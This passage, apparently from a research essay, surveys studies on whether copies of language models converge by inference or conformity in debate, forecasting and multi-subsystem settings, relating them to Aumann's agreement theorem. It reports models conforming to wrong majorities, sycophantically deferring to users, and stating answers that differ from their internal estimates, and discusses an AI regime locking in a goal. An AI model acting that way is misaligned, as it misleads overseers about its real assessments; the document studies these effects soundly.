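Konigsberg's main objection would remain even if the copies shared a prior. Aumann's theorem is about the probabilities reasoners assign to events, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text. It may output "there is a 70% chance of rain" because that sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt, without having any estimate of the chance of rain. Two copies can also give different answers to the same prompt because the software picks each word partly at random. Konigsberg calls this "pseudo-disagreement". Neither copy has seen anything the other hasn't, so on this view the difference comes from the model and isn't evidence about the world.

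Konigsberg allows that systems with calibrated probability estimates may need separate treatment. One reason they might is that the agreement protocols of Collina and colleagues don't require a predictor to have beliefs. They require only that its predictions match the outcomes, given what the other party has just predicted. If a language model's "70%" meets that requirement, it can serve as a belief in those protocols, however it was produced. A model may need help to meet it. In the maze experiments by Shi and colleagues, the models' stated probabilities became much more useful after a small network had learned to correct them.

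Differences between samples can also be informative. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half hard, and we can't tell which are which. Its samples are right 95% of the time on easy questions and 55% on hard ones, so a single sample is right 75% of the time. If two samples agree, their answer is right about 85% of the time. If they differ, each has an even chance of being right. The second sample changes our estimate of the truth even though the model received no new evidence, much as an extra simulation run would for a subsystem with a small computing budget.

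Konigsberg accepts that disagreement can signal a difficult question, but treats this as information about the models. In practice, disagreement can also help predict whether the models are right. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from seven providers to judge whether each of 600 computer programs was correct. The majority was right 65% of the time when the first, independent votes split four to three, and 86% of the time on all the other programs.

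### What ideal reasoners would do

Ideal reasoners with the same prior and the same evidence would agree without communicating. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents' decisions auditable, calls applying Aumann's theorem to debate among language models "a modeling assumption, not a theorem".

Language models are more fairly compared with Hanson's reasoners, who make errors in their calculations. Such a reasoner would treat another's answer as the result of one more imperfect calculation and weight it by its likely accuracy. A group that did this would converge by inference, and its answer would be at least as good as that of a simple vote. Models could also converge by conformity, adopting an answer because others gave it, whether or not those answers are good evidence, or they may fail to converge.

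It is hard to tell from a single case whether a model is inferring or conforming, because following a majority is often sensible. Researchers get better evidence by measuring whether debate improves accuracy, and by changing one part of the messages to see how the models respond.

### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical model in which debate makes the agents no more accurate on average. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its tally. After each round, the agent adds its own answer and the ones it heard to its tallies.

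Suppose there are two possible answers, and each of five agents starts with a tally of six for the right one and four for the wrong one. Each agent answers in proportion to its tally, so it is right with probability 60%, and then adds all five answers to the tally. On average, three of the five answers in the first round are right, so the tallies become nine and six, which is still 60%. If all five are right, the share rises to 11/15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7/15, or 47%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the share stays at exactly 60%, however many rounds there are. The same result holds whenever each agent's probability for the right answer equals the average among the agents it hears.

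This resembles the rule that a Bayesian cannot predict which way a message will move her, but that rule averages over the cases where an event happens and the cases where it doesn't. In the cases where it happens, evidence raises her probability on average. In the model of Choi and colleagues, the average stays flat even for the right answer. Their agents learn what the group tends to answer, but don't account for how likely a well-informed reasoner would be to give that answer. The theorem therefore describes evenly balanced conformity and doesn't apply to ideal inference.

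A majority vote can still help when the agents are independent. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, but if they all copy a single agent, that falls to 60%.

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven sets of questions, using groups of five agents and up to five rounds. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent answered 72% of questions correctly on average, a vote without debate 77%, and the best form of debate 74%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%. Debate lowered accuracy most in arithmetic, where the Qwen agents' majority vote was right 99% of the time without debate and 67% after five rounds in which each agent read all the others' answers.

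Debate can improve accuracy under other assumptions. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, describe a theorem by Hu and colleagues in which an unobserved concept governs the agents' answers. If at least one agent starts with an answer that fits the true concept better than any other, debate raises expected accuracy, and under further conditions it beats the initial vote. They argue that the two theorems are compatible because debate is neutral when the agents are alike and can help when one of them starts with a better answer.

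In practice, a correct answer seems to spread more easily when more agents give it. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, showed GPT-4o the answers of four other agents and controlled how many were right. When none were right, GPT-4o answered 6% of questions correctly. One correct answer raised this to only 14%, while two raised it to 61% and three to 89%.

### How much of the convergence is conformity

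Models often change their answers without seeing anyone else's, so comparing answers before and after a debate exaggerates the effect of the discussion. Hao and colleagues measured this with five GPT-4o agents and 1,040 multiple-choice questions on which the agents had disagreed. Simply asking the agents to reconsider changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29% changed to another agent's answer after the agents saw the others' choices without any reasons. Of these changes, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

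If the agents were learning from arguments, seeing the reasoning should have improved their answers. Another 487 answers changed only when the agents also saw one another's reasoning, but 146 of these changes were corrections and 166 were new errors. On the full set of 4,900 questions, a vote after one round of debate was right 77.35% of the time, the same as a vote after the agents reconsidered separately, though the debate used 57% more text.

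Shu found a similar pattern with seven different models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Qwen3-max. The models first judged the 600 programs independently, then debated for three rounds. Because some responses were unreadable, only 291 programs had a complete record, and these were easier than the rest. The models were unanimous on 39.5% of the 291 before the debate, 95.2% after one round and 99.3% after three. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. In the first round, 96% of the verdict changes were towards the majority the model had just seen.

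Shu then repeated the first round with parts of the messages removed or replaced. The table shows the results for the 280 programs with readable responses in every version.

| What the judges saw before their second verdict | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| No second verdict (independent votes only) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Only a request to look again | 83.6% |
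| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

A second look without any communication produced about four-fifths of the increase. Adding the reasons to the real verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 percentage points. When the verdicts were random, about 90% of the judges' changes still followed the majority they were shown. The judges couldn't have known that these verdicts were random, so following them wasn't necessarily unreasonable, but their changes clearly didn't depend on an argument about the program.

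Debate also removed the disagreement that could have flagged wrong answers. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and the vote was split on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and the vote was unanimous on all of them. A designer who sends contested cases to a human reviewer should therefore record the independent votes before the models see each other's answers or even reconsider their own.

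### What moves a model to change its answer

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied groups of three copies of a model, using Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The groups answered 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety, with three rounds of debate. For comparison, the same copies reconsidered their own answers for three rounds without seeing the others'.

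The researchers sometimes interrupted a copy just after it had read the others' messages and made it answer before it wrote any reasoning. Among Qwen answers that changed during debate, 65% had already changed to the final answer at this point, compared with 22% when copies reconsidered alone. The gap was smaller for Llama (52% against 35%) and similar for Gemma (49% against 13%). In many cases, then, a copy had reached its new answer before it wrote the reasoning that appeared to explain it.

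The content of the messages still mattered. With Qwen, a message containing only another copy's reasoning multiplied the odds of adopting that copy's answer over the original one by about 3.7, compared with about 1.8 for a message containing only the answer. All three models also gave more weight to an agent described as having a strong track record than to one with a poor record. The track record mattered more than whether the description called the agent a professor, just as accuracy would matter more than status to an ideal reasoner.

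But the copies gave extra weight to answers labelled as their own, which an ideal reasoner would not do. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses, so that a copy saw another's words as its own and its own words as another's. Labelling a response as the copy's own multiplied the odds that the copy would give that response's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Both responses came from identical weights and the same question, so a copy has no reason to expect its own to be more accurate. Hanson's reasoners could disagree indefinitely because each exempted its own method from suspicion, and the copies' preference for text labelled as their own has a similar effect.

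A copy's stated answer may also poorly reflect what it has computed. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal activity of four models that had switched to a unanimous majority's answer. All four could still represent an intermediate step behind their original answer, even when the researchers hid that answer. With it hidden, the models must have worked out the step again from the question while stating the majority's conclusion. Hiding the earlier answer also made Qwen3.5-4B switch on 89% of questions instead of 8%. If a stated answer can differ from a model's own estimate, exchanging answers doesn't make the estimates common knowledge, and Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them.

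Models can also reach the same answer for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that correctly chose atropine for a slow heartbeat but gave three mutually exclusive accounts of how the drug works. The study tested groups of three agents with one round of debate on 500 questions from a medical exam and 499 from a harder set, mainly with Qwen 2.5 72B. Among agents that chose the same answer, debate reduced the share of contradictory reasoning steps from 10% to 4% on the first set and from 14% to 5% on the second. But their reasoning also became slightly less similar in meaning, and accuracy didn't improve significantly on either set.

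The fall in contradictions is less certain than the fall in similarity. After debate, there were many more questions on which no two agents chose the same answer, and the measure of contradictions leaves those questions out. If Wang and Yang count every such question as full of contradictions, the improvement disappears.

### How much agreement is worth

Three agents who agree provide less evidence if they tend to be wrong about the same questions. Batra and colleagues express this as a number of effective independent voters,

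3/(1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between one agent's being right and another's. If the agents' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and they count as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and they count as one.

On 600 of the questions, the groups debated for twelve rounds. Groups whose copies disagreed at first ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when the copies reconsidered alone. Between 94% and 99% of these groups were unanimous by the last round, compared with about 36% without communication.

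For *n* agents, the same formula is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation ρ of 0.3, fifty agents would count as about 3.2 independent voters, and adding thousands more would not bring the number above 3.4. Konigsberg makes the related point that models with similar training may agree because of what they have in common, rather than because each assessed the question separately. *TRACE* concludes that adding another agent helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the others'.

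In the three-round debates, the majority answer after debate was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the initial vote for Qwen and Gemma, and for Llama the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. If debate worked by inference, each agent would absorb what the others had to offer, so losing their independence would do no harm and the group's answer would be clearly better than a vote. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3 to 7 percentage points more common than among copies that reconsidered alone. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it adopted the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases.

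This pattern explains how debate can make individual agents more accurate without improving the group. An agent in the minority becomes more accurate, on average, by joining a majority that is usually right, but a vote would have chosen the majority's answer anyway. The models respond to reasons and track records, which shows that some inference takes place, but most of the measured convergence comes from reconsidering the question and following the majority. Neither requires the inferences about other reasoners that lead ideal Bayesians to agree.

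### When models fail to converge

Language models can fail to agree even when the choice doesn't matter. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group a random starting number between 0 and 50. The group had up to 50 rounds to settle on any one of these numbers. Every agent saw all the proposals, and no number was better than another.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs with groups of 4, 8 or 16 honest agents ended in a valid agreement. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 16%. Success fell from 47% with four agents to 33% with sixteen. Most failures came from running out of time. When Qwen3-14B's instructions warned that some agents might be malicious, although none were, its success rate was 59%, compared with 75% without the warning.

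In a follow-up, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to fifteen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, which saw only the proposals from the previous round. Without any malicious agents, the groups agreed in six to nine of the ten trials run at each setting. The researchers then added a filter that removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent chose its next number. With the filter, all ten groups reached agreement, compared with six of ten without it.

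These failures don't contradict Aumann's theorem, because the theorem concerns estimates of a fact and these agents only needed to coordinate. An ordinary program could solve Berdoz and colleagues' task in one round by telling every agent to adopt the lowest starting number. Subsystems that have to act together would therefore do well to choose between equally good plans by a fixed rule instead of discussing them until they all agree.

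Discussion can also produce disagreement. In the medical debates, the three Qwen agents all gave different answers on 0.4% of the exam questions before debating and on 15.2% afterward. This may be partly specific to Qwen, since the figure after debate was 2% for Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions from the harder set.

### Older and newer models

Most of these experiments used small or already old models. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o all date from 2024, and most of the open models have about 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some of Shu's judges were newer, but several were the cheaper versions that companies offer alongside their main models. A stronger model might follow arguments better or be more confident in its first answer.

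*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested newer models, although these are no longer at the frontier either. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 questions about political and social issues. Some groups used a single model, some used three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol), and some combined Terra with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

In 92% to 97% of comparisons, a member's final choice was the same as its first, whereas Shu's judges converged rapidly. The two results are hard to compare because the opinion questions had no correct answers, and members that started with the same choice had little reason to change it. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often initial disagreements lasted.

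Whether the members expressed agreement with each other's arguments depended mostly on the tone Qian told them to adopt. With friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% with hostile instructions. In the two-member groups, members changed their choice after only about 5% of turns.

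## Language models given different evidence or different thinking time

Forecasting experiments come closer to Aumann's setting than debates on shared facts do, because researchers can give each model different information about a real event and later check what happened.

### Forecasting with divided information

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. One question was whether new US claims for unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in a particular week. They used a language model to condense human forecasters' comments on each question into three separate pieces of information. For the unemployment question, these covered recent weekly totals, other signs of a weak labour market, and differences between states.

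The models worked in groups of three. Each made a forecast, read the other two forecasts and the reasons for them, and then forecast again. The group's forecast was the median. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | Log loss before the exchange | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | One piece each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
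| Three different models | All three pieces each | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three copies of one model | One piece each | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Three copies of one model | All three pieces each | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Only the improvement in the second row was statistically significant (*p* = 0.017), and it would narrowly miss the stricter threshold often used for four tests. It was also small, with the typical probability that these groups gave to the actual outcome rising from about 60.6% to 61.8%.

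If the models were pooling evidence, the exchange should have helped most when each had a different piece. The experiment couldn't test this properly because the information was of little use. Before any exchange, models with all three pieces were not significantly more accurate than models with none. The mixed groups' gain therefore probably came from differences between the models. Schneider and Schramm also had no groups that reconsidered their forecasts without an exchange, and they don't report how far the forecasts moved towards each other.

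### Exchanging reasons or only numbers

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested three copies of GPT-5.4-mini on 375 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to 30 short documents per question. The researchers ranked the documents by relevance, showed the top half to all three copies, and divided the rest among them. When a question had 30 documents, each copy saw the 15 shared ones and five that no other copy had. The copies made forecasts, read one another's probabilities and reasons, and then forecast once more. The final forecast was an average that gave more weight to probabilities near 0 or 1.

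The table gives the average squared error, which would be 0.25 for someone who always said 50%.

| Documents | What the copies exchanged | Squared error | Correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half divided | Nothing | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Half divided | Probabilities and yes-or-no answers | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| Half divided | Probabilities, answers and reasons | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| All shared | Probabilities, answers and reasons | 0.193 | 75.7% |

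The benefit of dividing the documents is uncertain. Three runs of the system with GPT-5.4-mini had an average error of 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the gap between 0.178 and 0.193 could be chance. Some of the gap may also depend on the final weighting. With a simple average, the error was 0.196 with divided documents and 0.202 in an ordinary debate where every copy saw all the documents.

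The benefit of exchanging reasons is better supported. Even the three-run average error of 0.189 is well below the 0.211 for bare probabilities. Exchanging reasons also lowered the error for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 0.184 to 0.163, and slightly for Llama 4 Scout.

One question was whether buyers would commit between $1.8 billion and $2 billion to a sale of digital tokens. Two copies had read about a record-breaking sale and gave probabilities of 97% and 93%. The third had a page from the exchange that ran the sale, which showed commitments of $276 million, and gave 1%. After reading its reasons, the other two also gave 1%. In the debates on shared information, most changes followed the majority, but here the majority adopted the estimate of the one copy with decisive evidence.

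Li and colleagues explain the failure of bare probabilities with a theorem that processing data cannot add information to it, and argue that copies that exchange only numbers can therefore only lose information. This doesn't follow when the copies have different evidence, because each number depends on documents the listener hasn't seen and so can give the listener new information. In Aumann's coin example, if Alice and Bob each see one toss and both say 2/3, both move to 3/4, just as they would if they had shared their tosses.

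Alice can infer Bob's toss from his number only because she knows how many tosses he saw and how he reasons. A copy that receives only "1%" isn't told which documents the other copy was given, and may not be able to estimate how often a copy with misleading documents would report the same number. If the other copy also gives its reason, most of this inference is unnecessary, so the successful exchanges were closer to sharing evidence directly than to the standard protocol.

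Sharing evidence is only part of the explanation, because a single copy that received all the documents had an error of 0.216, compared with 0.201 for one that received none. An ideal reasoner's expected error can't rise with more evidence, so the copies evidently misused some of what they read. Dividing the documents may have helped partly by making important facts easier to notice. Some documents also revealed the outcome. On another question about a token sale, one copy cited a market page showing that the answer was "No". The experiment is therefore better evidence that copies can pass facts to each other than that they can predict the future.

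Li and colleagues also give a simple model of why divided evidence should help. Suppose a share *s* of each copy's error comes from the shared documents and the rest from its private ones. If both sources vary equally and independently, the correlation between two copies' errors is

*s*²/(*s*² + (1 − *s*)²).

At *s* = 1/2 this is 0.5. Three copies would then count as 1.5 voters by the formula for effective independent voters, compared with one when they share all the documents. But the model leaves out mistakes that come from the weights. When asked whether Google would release Gemini 3.0 on November 28, all three copies knew it had come out on November 18 but still gave probabilities of at least 93%, because they read "on" as "by". They all moved to 3% after the exchange, though they might have noticed the mistake by rereading the question on their own.

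### How far the forecasts moved

The variance between the copies' forecasts fell by 73% after the exchange, so the typical gap between them shrank by about half. When every copy had all the documents, the variance fell by 90% to 92%, and the typical gap by about 70%.

Li and colleagues conclude that private evidence protects the copies from herding. But when they divided the documents at random instead of by relevance, the variance also fell by 90% to 92%, even though each copy still had private evidence. The random division gave an error of 0.188, which is hard to distinguish from 0.178 given the variation between runs. So the experiment doesn't show that the remaining disagreement was useful.

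Ideal reasoners with a common prior could also disagree after one exchange, but with further exchanges they would come to agree without losing accuracy. In this experiment, another round of discussion raised the error from 0.178 to 0.196. The increase may again be chance, but it gives no sign that the copies were approaching the pooled estimate.

### Keeping only what both sides accept

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that debaters who aim for consensus throw away information. They model such a debate as a filter that passes on only the points both debaters accept. A judge who has the full record can apply this filter too, so an ideal judge does at least as well with the full record as with the agreed points alone. The judge does strictly better with the full record if the discarded disagreements would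 sometimes change the verdict.

For example, suppose two checkers independently assess whether a program has a bug, and half of all programs have one. One checker is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, so they disagree in 42% of cases. If a third model, acting as judge, sees only the verdicts they agree on, it has to guess in the remaining cases and is right 75% of the time overall. If it sees both verdicts and knows the checkers' records, it can follow the better checker and be right 90% of the time.

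This is an argument against making agreement the goal. It doesn't contradict the claim that ideal Bayesians agree, because they do so only after taking each other's estimates into account. The argument also assumes an ideal judge, and a real one may do worse with a longer record. Chen and colleagues then rank collaborative debate, in which each side looks for points the other has missed, above consensus-seeking debate. Their proof treats the messages as the same in both debates, but debaters with different aims would probably write different ones.

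In the experiments, pairs of models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's answers. They were scored from 0 to 100, with missed mistakes penalised more than false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 alone. Its score rose to 82.1 when it debated towards consensus with Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 77.3 alone, but fell to 76.9 with Mistral Small, which scored 62.4 alone. The stronger model sometimes gave up correct judgements to agree with the weaker one. Collaborative debate did better than consensus-seeking with both partners, scoring 83.5 with Llama-3.1-70B and 79.4 with Mistral Small, though the latter was still below GPT-4o-mini's score alone.

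### Disagreement between training runs

Neural networks trained on the same evidence can still disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design on the same images, varying only the random starting weights or the order of the images. The two networks disagreed about as often as each one erred, or somewhat less. Networks with a 10% error rate typically disagreed on around 8% to 10% of images. They would have disagreed on none if they had made the same mistakes, and on 20% if they had never erred on the same image.

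Jiang and colleagues proved that the rate at which two training runs disagree equals their error rate, on average, if the set of all possible runs is calibrated. Suppose 80% of runs label certain images "cat" and 20% label them "dog", and 80% of these images really are cats. The chance that two runs give different labels is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The chance that one run is wrong is also 32%, because the correct label is "cat" as often as a run's label is. Researchers could therefore estimate the error rate from disagreement without knowing the right answers.

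Kirsch and Gal (2022) replied in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the result follows almost immediately from the calibration it assumes, and that checking calibration on new data requires the correct answers. They also found that calibration gets worse where the networks disagree more, which is where an estimate of the error would be most useful.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a classifier 60,000 times to test whether some runs are better than others. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other half. So two runs may disagree about many images without either being more accurate overall, in which case accuracy gives no reason to prefer either run's answers. The result held for standard training, but not when training was unstable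 or the test images came from a different source.

Language models show a similar but less uniform pattern. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty pretraining runs and finds that training is largely stable across random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that separately trained models give to the next word. The models' predictions diverged during training, and only the larger models' predictions slowly converged again. If these probabilities are the nearest thing a language model has to a prior, larger models trained alike come closer to sharing a prior than smaller ones do, especially for common words.

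### Different amounts of thinking

Two runs of one trained model can use the same weights and evidence but different amounts of computation, like the two subsystems that ran 100 and 10,000 simulations. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning they write out before answering.

Few studies count how often answers differ between effort levels. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro graded 200 proofs at its default setting and at high effort. It used about four times as much reasoning at high effort but changed only ten decisions, or 5%, and its accuracy stayed at 84% because the changes cancelled out. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest, so at least 12% of its decisions must have changed.

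In forecasting, the effect of reasoning effort depends on the model and the method. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 90 Polymarket questions. At low effort, a plain search-and-answer method became much less accurate, while the accuracy of a method that broke each question into parts stayed fairly stable. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that effort significantly affected the quality of probability estimates for only four of nine models. GPT-5.2 improved from low to medium effort but gained little more at high. Both studies compare overall scores, which can hide many individual changes, as the ten cancelled decisions show.

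More thinking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) finds that extra reasoning mostly corrects errors at first, but beyond about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) it spoils more answers than it corrects. Some apparent reversals occur only because a run hits its limit before finishing. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that excluding such runs lowers the share of questions on which one model lost a correct answer from 11.7% to 3.3%, though substantial rates remain on harder questions. A longer run is therefore not always more reliable than a low-effort one.

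### Whether less thinking leads to deference

The closest evidence on deference comes from *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), in which a user presses a model to accept an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 gave way on 1 of 80 problems that it could solve and 13 of 24 that it couldn't. With reasoning at its maximum, the two models tested never adopted the user's answer, one in 548 conversations and the other in 648. This suggests that models often defer because they can't check an answer, and that more thinking lets them check it.

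Other models' answers can also influence a model's own. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), asking models to reason step by step cut their conformity to a unanimous group from 13.3% to 6.7%. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models rarely followed wrong peers on facts they knew, but almost always followed them on questions nobody could answer.

A low-effort run would probably defer to a high-effort one on hard questions, but it might defer to any confident answer, even a wrong one. An ideal reasoner would consider the other party's reliability as well as its confidence. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that models consider reliability. GPT-3.5-turbo deferred to the more capable GPT-4.1-nano 74% to 78% of the time, whether its instructions gave it high or low status. But a weaker model might also defer often just because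 it is less sure of its own answers.

Instructions alone may not get models to defer to peers only when those peers are right. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) finds that instructions that make models resist incorrect peers also make them reject correct ones.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test unequal thinking time directly, by showing low-effort and high-effort runs of one model each other's answers. Such an experiment could work as follows:

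1. Choose a model whose effort can change without changing its weights. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), GPT-5.1 meets this condition, but DeepSeek-R1 doesn't, because it can't switch its thinking off.
2. Give every run the same evidence, and run each question twice at low effort and twice at high effort.
3. Show each run another run's answer, with no label, with its true effort level or with a false one. Repeat this with reasons included, and have some runs reconsider alone.
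4. Record how often each run switches when the other is right and when it is wrong.

The repeated runs are necessary because runs at the same effort also disagree. Suppose low-effort runs answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and high-effort runs answer 90% correctly, with independent errors. Two low-effort runs would then disagree on 42% of questions, but a low-effort and a high-effort run would disagree on only 34%. Without repeated runs at the same effort, a researcher might attribute disagreement to unequal effort when it comes from random sampling.

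When the low-effort and high-effort runs disagree, the high-effort one is right about 79% of the time. An ideal low-effort run that knew these figures would always switch, and an ideal high-effort run would keep its answer but lower its confidence from 90% to 79%. Real copies make many of the same errors, so the researchers would have to estimate the figures from separate questions. If low-effort runs switched as often with the label "low effort" as with the label "high effort", they would be ignoring the difference in computing time.

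## The parts of an AI regime that share a goal

Copies of one AI system may eventually run whole institutions. In the extreme case, a single AI regime would govern the world, and all its subsystems would have the same goal and would have started as copies of the same model. One might manage a power grid while another designs vaccines, so they would see different data and have different amounts of compute. No such regime exists, so claims about it rest on argument, theorems about ideal reasoners and experiments with far simpler systems.

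### Whether a shared goal is enough

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. The term here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Many human institutions are stable even though their members want other things. An institution whose AI members shared its goal from the start could stay stable more easily, and it could also test them, reset them and have them supervise one another. This argument is about stability, though, and AI members that loyally serve one goal can still get in each other's way.

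Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggested that copied minds could consent to deletion after a limited time, before different experiences changed their values. Frequent resets would also keep subsystems close to a common prior. But a reset erases whatever a subsystem has learned and not yet passed on.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai expects AI systems to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can, for example by merging into one agent that pursues a combination of their goals. Dai's later post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* adds that copies of one system could have this advantage even if their goals were not written as an explicit formula, as long as they all served the same person. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts companies that preserve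 and share everything that millions of copies learn.

Hanson finds it implausible on its face that AI would be vastly better at coordination. He wrote that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", because many other factors matter. Dai replied that most real-world coordination costs seem to come from differences in values. In a large company, some people shirk, managers spend time watching them, and departments fight over power. A shared goal would remove the motive for most of this.

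Even with a shared goal, the vaccine designer would not know what the grid manager has seen. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued for decentralised decisions because so much useful knowledge is local, and that problem would remain if everyone were perfectly loyal. Merging doesn't solve it either, because when two subsystems already share a goal, the whole difficulty is combining what they know.

No one in this exchange measures how much of coordination costs comes from values and how much from information. In an experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, honest agents failed to agree on a number in most runs, which gives Hanson some support, though only for small models.

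### From beliefs to decisions

Ideal subsystems wouldn't need to tell each other everything to agree. Cave (1983) and Bacharach (1985) extended Aumann's theorem to decisions, and under their extension, common knowledge of the subsystems' plans is enough. The proof requires that the subsystems be like-minded, meaning that they would make the same decision given the same information, and that their decision rule satisfy the sure-thing principle.

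Moses and Nachum objected in 1990 that both conditions refer to information that the reasoners could never have in Aumann's framework. *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results* (Tarbush, 2016) illustrates this with a woman who always knows whether it is very sunny or raining heavily. She takes an umbrella either way, for shade or for shelter. The sure-thing principle implies that she should also take one when she doesn't know which it is. But she knows the weather in every state of the model, so the model contains no state in which she doesn't know it.

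Adding one more state to the model would not be enough. Samet (2010), in *Agreeing to Disagree: The Non-Probabilistic Case*, points out that in Aumann's framework a reasoner is never simply more ignorant in one state than in another. For example, if Alice has checked an open valve, she knows that it is open. If she hasn't checked it, she knows that she doesn't know it is open, which she could not know if she had checked. Each situation therefore gives her knowledge that she lacks in the other.

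The case of Columbo, who would arrest suspect A, and Maigret, who would arrest nobody, has the same flaw. Bacharach's conditions require specifying what Columbo would do with Maigret's information. Maigret knows that Columbo has ruled out either B or C, but not which. Bonanno and Nehring explain that Columbo could never be in that position, because he would have to know that he had ruled out one of them without knowing which.

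There are several ways to repair the flaw. Tarbush adds imaginary states in which one reasoner knows less, while the others believe that nothing has changed. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, give a version of the result that avoids the flaw. According to an earlier paper by Tarbush, *Agreeing on decisions* (2013), Aumann and Hart assume that a decision doesn't depend on what reasoners know about one another's knowledge. This assumption suits a choice between two ways of fixing a pump, but not a subsystem's decision about whether to send a warning, because the right choice there depends on whether the recipient already knows.

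Samet's repair is probably the most useful to a designer, because it compares two reasoners in the same state. If Bob knows Alice's decision, and knows that she has all the information he has, he should decide the same. In Samet's story, two detectives collect clues together until Bob goes home, and Alice keeps working. Bob knows that he would have reached her decision if he had her clues, because they learned the same method.

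Samet's proof that decisions must match when they are common knowledge is short:

1. Add a third detective, Dummy, who knows only what is common knowledge among the others. Assume that Dummy can also follow the principle.
2. Alice knows everything that Dummy knows, and Dummy knows her decision. Dummy therefore decides as she does.
3. The same is true of Bob, so Dummy also decides as he does.
4. Alice and Bob must therefore have made the same decision.

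The police procedure that Columbo and Maigret follow violates Samet's principle. Maigret knows that Columbo knows everything Maigret knows, and that Columbo will arrest A, yet Maigret arrests nobody. A subsystem that maximises expected value under a common prior satisfies Samet's principle, ties aside, for the same reason that it satisfies the sure-thing principle.

Two subsystems can still have common knowledge that their estimates differ, as an example from Bonanno and Nehring shows. Suppose a repair will cost either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and only a local subsystem has inspected the machine. The central subsystem expects a cost of 2. Both know the local subsystem's estimate is 1 or 3, so both know they disagree. The theorem still holds because the local estimate itself isn't common knowledge. Once the local subsystem reports its estimate, the central one should adopt it.

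### Two subsystems and two methods

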